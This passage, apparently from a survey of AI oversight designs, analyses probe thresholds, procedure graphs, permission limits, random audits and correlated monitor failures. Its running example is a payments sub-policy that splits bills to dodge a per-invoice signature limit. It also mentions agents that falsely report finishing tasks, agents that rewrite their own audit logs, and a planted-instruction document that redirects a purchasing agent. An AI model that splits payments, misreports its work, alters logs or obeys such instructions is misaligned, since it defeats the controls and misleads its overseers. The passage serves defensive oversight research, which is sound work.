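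Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that detectors with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a fixed alarm threshold. A monitor that used both text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957 for recognising high-stakes requests, but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. The threshold was stricter than necessary, because fewer than 1% of harmless requests set it off. Another detector, which predicted whether an agent would obey a planted instruction, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% setting. When Gao set two related detectors to allow 10% false alarms, their false alarm rates on new cases were 19% and 20%.

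Setting a threshold takes clean examples too. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a company needs at least n independent clean cases, where

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 59. Even then, the threshold may be so high that the detector catches almost nothing.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to recognise false statements in agents' reports. It caught 19% of the runs that contained one when they allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, 57% at 2%, and all 37 of them at 5%. But the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms are independent from turn to turn, a rate of 2% per turn sets off the detector in

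1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of clean runs, and a rate of 5% does so in 56%. The true figures may be lower, because turns in the same run resemble one another, but a supervisor that paid for each false alarm would find the perfect detection rate much less attractive.

Results are more encouraging for detecting agents that falsely claim to have finished a task. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three small open models and reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. The two language models that read the full record, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, reached at most 0.84, though both are now old. When the risk score was high, the system prompted the agent to review its history and correct its report. This lowered the share of false reports by an average of 41 percentage points in two of the models.

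The probe may partly detect broken tools rather than false reports. Every false report in the data came from a task that the researchers had made impossible, while many of the true ones came from tasks that worked normally, so a probe that recognised a broken tool would score fairly well. The correction relies on the agent to find its own mistake, so it can help only with mistakes the agent can recognise.

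Gao points out that activations, like a summary, add no evidence of their own, because the model computes them from what it has read. An observer with the same text and unlimited computing power could match the probe, although its method might have to include a copy of the model. The probe can still be very useful to a supervisor that reads only a summary, because the probe draws on the full record without the supervisor having to read it.

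Even so, a probe may not help much with split bills. The company would need labelled examples of splitting to train a probe for it, and if it had those, it could count bills instead. A probe for false reports might not flag the splitting, because the sub-policy truthfully reported that it paid the suppliers. A probe for deliberate dishonesty might miss a habit that involves no deliberation. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* describes this limitation in a related method, which reads the concepts a model is actively working with. The method's developers concede that well-practised misbehaviour may bypass that part of the processing.

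Probes are better suited to faults that take many forms and are hard to define in a rule, such as helping with a cyberattack. But they need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider normally lacks. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying the runs through a different, open model and reading its activations. Their probe therefore measured how the open model reacted to the original model's behaviour, not what happened inside the original model.

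### Procedures stored in readable form

None of these designs lets the supervisor read the procedure itself. A company could change that by storing the procedure outside the model's weights. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, Leung, Shen and Ye (2026) propose storing it as a graph in which each node is a goal and each arrow marks a prerequisite. In their Minecraft example, a diamond axe requires diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron. A supervisor can read the chain, check that the prerequisites are correct, and see which one was missing when a plan failed.

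How much this reveals depends on how the agent uses the graph. If the system only includes the graph in the prompt, the model may follow it or may act on a habit stored in its weights. If it acts on habit, the supervisor has an accurate description of a procedure that the agent isn't using. The graph constrains what the agent does only if it serves as a hard gate, with a program that rejects any action whose prerequisites are missing.

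For the payments company, the graph might show that paying a bill above $5,000 requires a signature. With a hard gate attached to the bill, the sub-policy couldn't pay any part of it without that signature. But Leung and colleagues recommend goals as the unit because a goal stays the same however an agent achieves it. This is a weakness here because, if "enter the invoice" is a single goal, the graph looks the same whether the agent enters one invoice or four pieces of it.

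Someone also has to build the graph. A language model extracted the Minecraft graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, because a model that gets the order of steps wrong is writing the structure meant to correct it. They recommend automatic consistency checks and, where the stakes are high, expert review. In their experiments, imperfect graphs lowered agents' performance in the game but didn't make planning impossible. The experiments didn't measure whether a supervisor catches more faults.

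A readable procedure can also change after someone approves it. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and revise their own stored skills. A company that allows this has to review every revision, or the supervisor may be relying on an old version.

### Limits on tools and permissions

A supervisor needs less information about a sub-policy whose actions are restricted. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery system in which a supervisor delegates work to other agents, and the program gives each agent only the tools for its role. An agent that searches the literature can't start an expensive simulation, whatever it writes. The system also limits the number of steps, fixes the order of some procedures, and asks a scientist to decide at uncertain points. A separate debugging mode makes every tool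 available.

These limits are in code, which matters more than how strict they are. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a rule stated only in the prompt holds only when the model complies. In the experiments described earlier, agents also lost rules through compaction, which can't happen to rules in code. Telukunta and colleagues similarly want a gateway to check an agent's credentials at every tool call.

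The $5,000 limit is a permission limit, and the sub-policy got around it because the limit applied to each invoice. The company could instead allow at most $5,000 per supplier per month without a signature. The sub-policy could then pay the first $4,500 of each bill but not the next $4,500, so the unsigned total would be $13,500 instead of $54,000. However, an honest supplier with two $3,000 bills in a month would also have to wait for a signature. It would be better to attach each payment to a numbered bill and apply the limit to the bill's total, provided the sub-policy can't edit the numbers.

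With such a limit, the supervisor doesn't have to recognise a split bill. It still can't see what happens within the limit, such as a small payment to a forged account. The evidence for permission limits is mostly indirect. Cao and colleagues found that their system coordinated biomedical tasks better than existing systems, but they tested it as a whole, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the limits. In dos Santos and Oliveira's experiment, a check before each action removed about 20 proposed actions per episode while success rose, so such a check doesn't have to make an agent less useful. But it blocked impossible actions, whereas a company mainly needs to block actions that are possible but forbidden.

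### Random audits

When a supervisor can't read every record, it can read a few at random and penalise what it finds. Suppose a forbidden act gains g for the sub-policy whether or not anyone catches it, an audit catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F. The act then earns on average

g − p × F

which is negative only if F > g/p. At a detection rate of 5%, the penalty must exceed 20g. If the company also takes back the gain when it catches the act, 19g is the break-even point.

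In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders considers an agent that writes an essay from a library too large for anyone to check. The overseer compares the essay with a few random books and penalizes plagiarism in inverse proportion to the chance of detecting it. Saunders cites Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that a punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

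Here p is the chance that an audit catches the fault, not the chance that an audit takes place. If auditors check 5% of runs but recognise only 40% of the split bills they see, p is 2% and the penalty must exceed 50g. With a penalty of 20g, each split bill would still earn 0.6g on average. If the auditors check only whether each invoice is under the limit, they recognise no split bills, so no penalty is large enough to deter splitting.

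The sub-policy also has to know that the act is forbidden, as Saunders acknowledges. Training might still discourage a habit that the sub-policy doesn't represent as a fault, but only after a penalty. At a detection rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 split bills pass without one. Even after a penalty, the sub-policy may learn to avoid only the particular trick that auditors caught. Once the company stops training the sub-policy, penalties no longer change its behaviour, so an audit can still find faults but deters nothing unless the company retrains or replaces the sub-policy.

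Saunders identified two more side effects. An agent that is unsure what counts as forbidden may prefer acts that are harder to detect, such as paying one part of a bill each week. It may also avoid valuable work that carries some risk of an accidental offence. In Saunders's example, an agent writes about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that it might repeat one by accident. Mistaken audits make this worse. If 1% of honest acts lead to a penalty of 20g, the average penalty per honest act is 0.2g.

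Audits are useful even without penalties, because they measure how often faults occur. If 59 random audits find none, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of runs contain a fault its auditors would recognise. But audits are a weak way to catch individual faults. Auditing 5% of the 10,000 runs in the inspection example would find about 10 of the 200 faulty ones.

### Designs that fail together

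Combining two designs helps only if each catches faults that the other misses. Suppose the report misses 30% of faults and an alarm misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of faults escape both. If the alarm misses only faults that the report also misses, 20% escape both, the same as with the alarm alone.

Two checks are likely to miss the same faults when both depend on the same model. A sub-policy that doesn't treat splitting as a fault will leave it out of its report, attach high confidence to the result, and raise no alarm. Using a second copy of the model to write the report doesn't remove a shared blind spot. Telukunta and colleagues warn that even separate agents built on one base model can have correlated failures, and they recommend different base models for critical work. Different kinds of evidence can also overlap. In Gao's test with planted instructions, adding activations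 to a text monitor at the 10% setting changed none of its decisions about the bad cases.

Replay, rewritten reports, opening the record and audits all depend on the record being genuine. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, some agents can rewrite their own audit logs. An agent that does so defeats all four, so the company should keep the log where the sub-policy can't write to it. A genuine record can still contain a malicious document. Telukunta and colleagues describe one with hidden instructions for a purchasing agent, which then produces a harmless-looking summary of its actions. A supervisor that opens the original may read the same instructions and, if it is a language model, follow them.

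In the payments case, the most serious failure that several designs can share comes from the company's own rule. If the rule sets the limit per invoice, a gate, a readable procedure and an auditor that apply it perfectly will all approve the split bills. Using different models wouldn't help, because each would be checking for the wrong thing. A design that compares the payments with something outside the rule, such as the original bills or the suppliers' own statements, has a better chance of catching the split.

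| Design | What the supervisor learns | What stays hidden | Main cost | Evidence | Split bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status signals and replay | Confidence, surprise and past steps | The rules behind a skill | Storage and attention | Worked examples; small gain in a related test | Visible on replay, but nothing prompts one |
| Required fields | Chosen facts in every report | Facts without a field | A few words | Experiments on handoffs | Exposed by a field for bills received |
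| Report rewritten from the record | Events as another writer sees them | Details that seem unimportant | A model that reads the whole record | Experiments with text games | Exposed if the task mentions signatures |
| Record on demand | Any recorded action | The procedure | Reading time | Tests with eight models | Exposed if the view connects payments with bills |
| Alarm that skips layers | That a preset condition occurred | Everything without a condition | False alarms | No direct test | Exposed by a count of bills |
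| Activation detector | A risk score | The reason for the score | Labelled examples and access to the model | Several tests, with detection from 0% to 93% | Doubtful, because the splitting is habitual |
| Readable procedure | The intended steps | Habits in the weights | Building and checking it | Task performance only | Stopped by a hard gate on the whole bill |
| Permission limit | That some acts can't happen | Conduct within the limit | Delays to honest work | Mostly indirect | Stopped if the limit applies to bills |
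| Random audit | Faults in a sample and a rough fault rate | Runs outside the sample | Reading time and mistaken penalties | Arithmetic under strong assumptions | Exposed in sampled runs if auditors compare bills |
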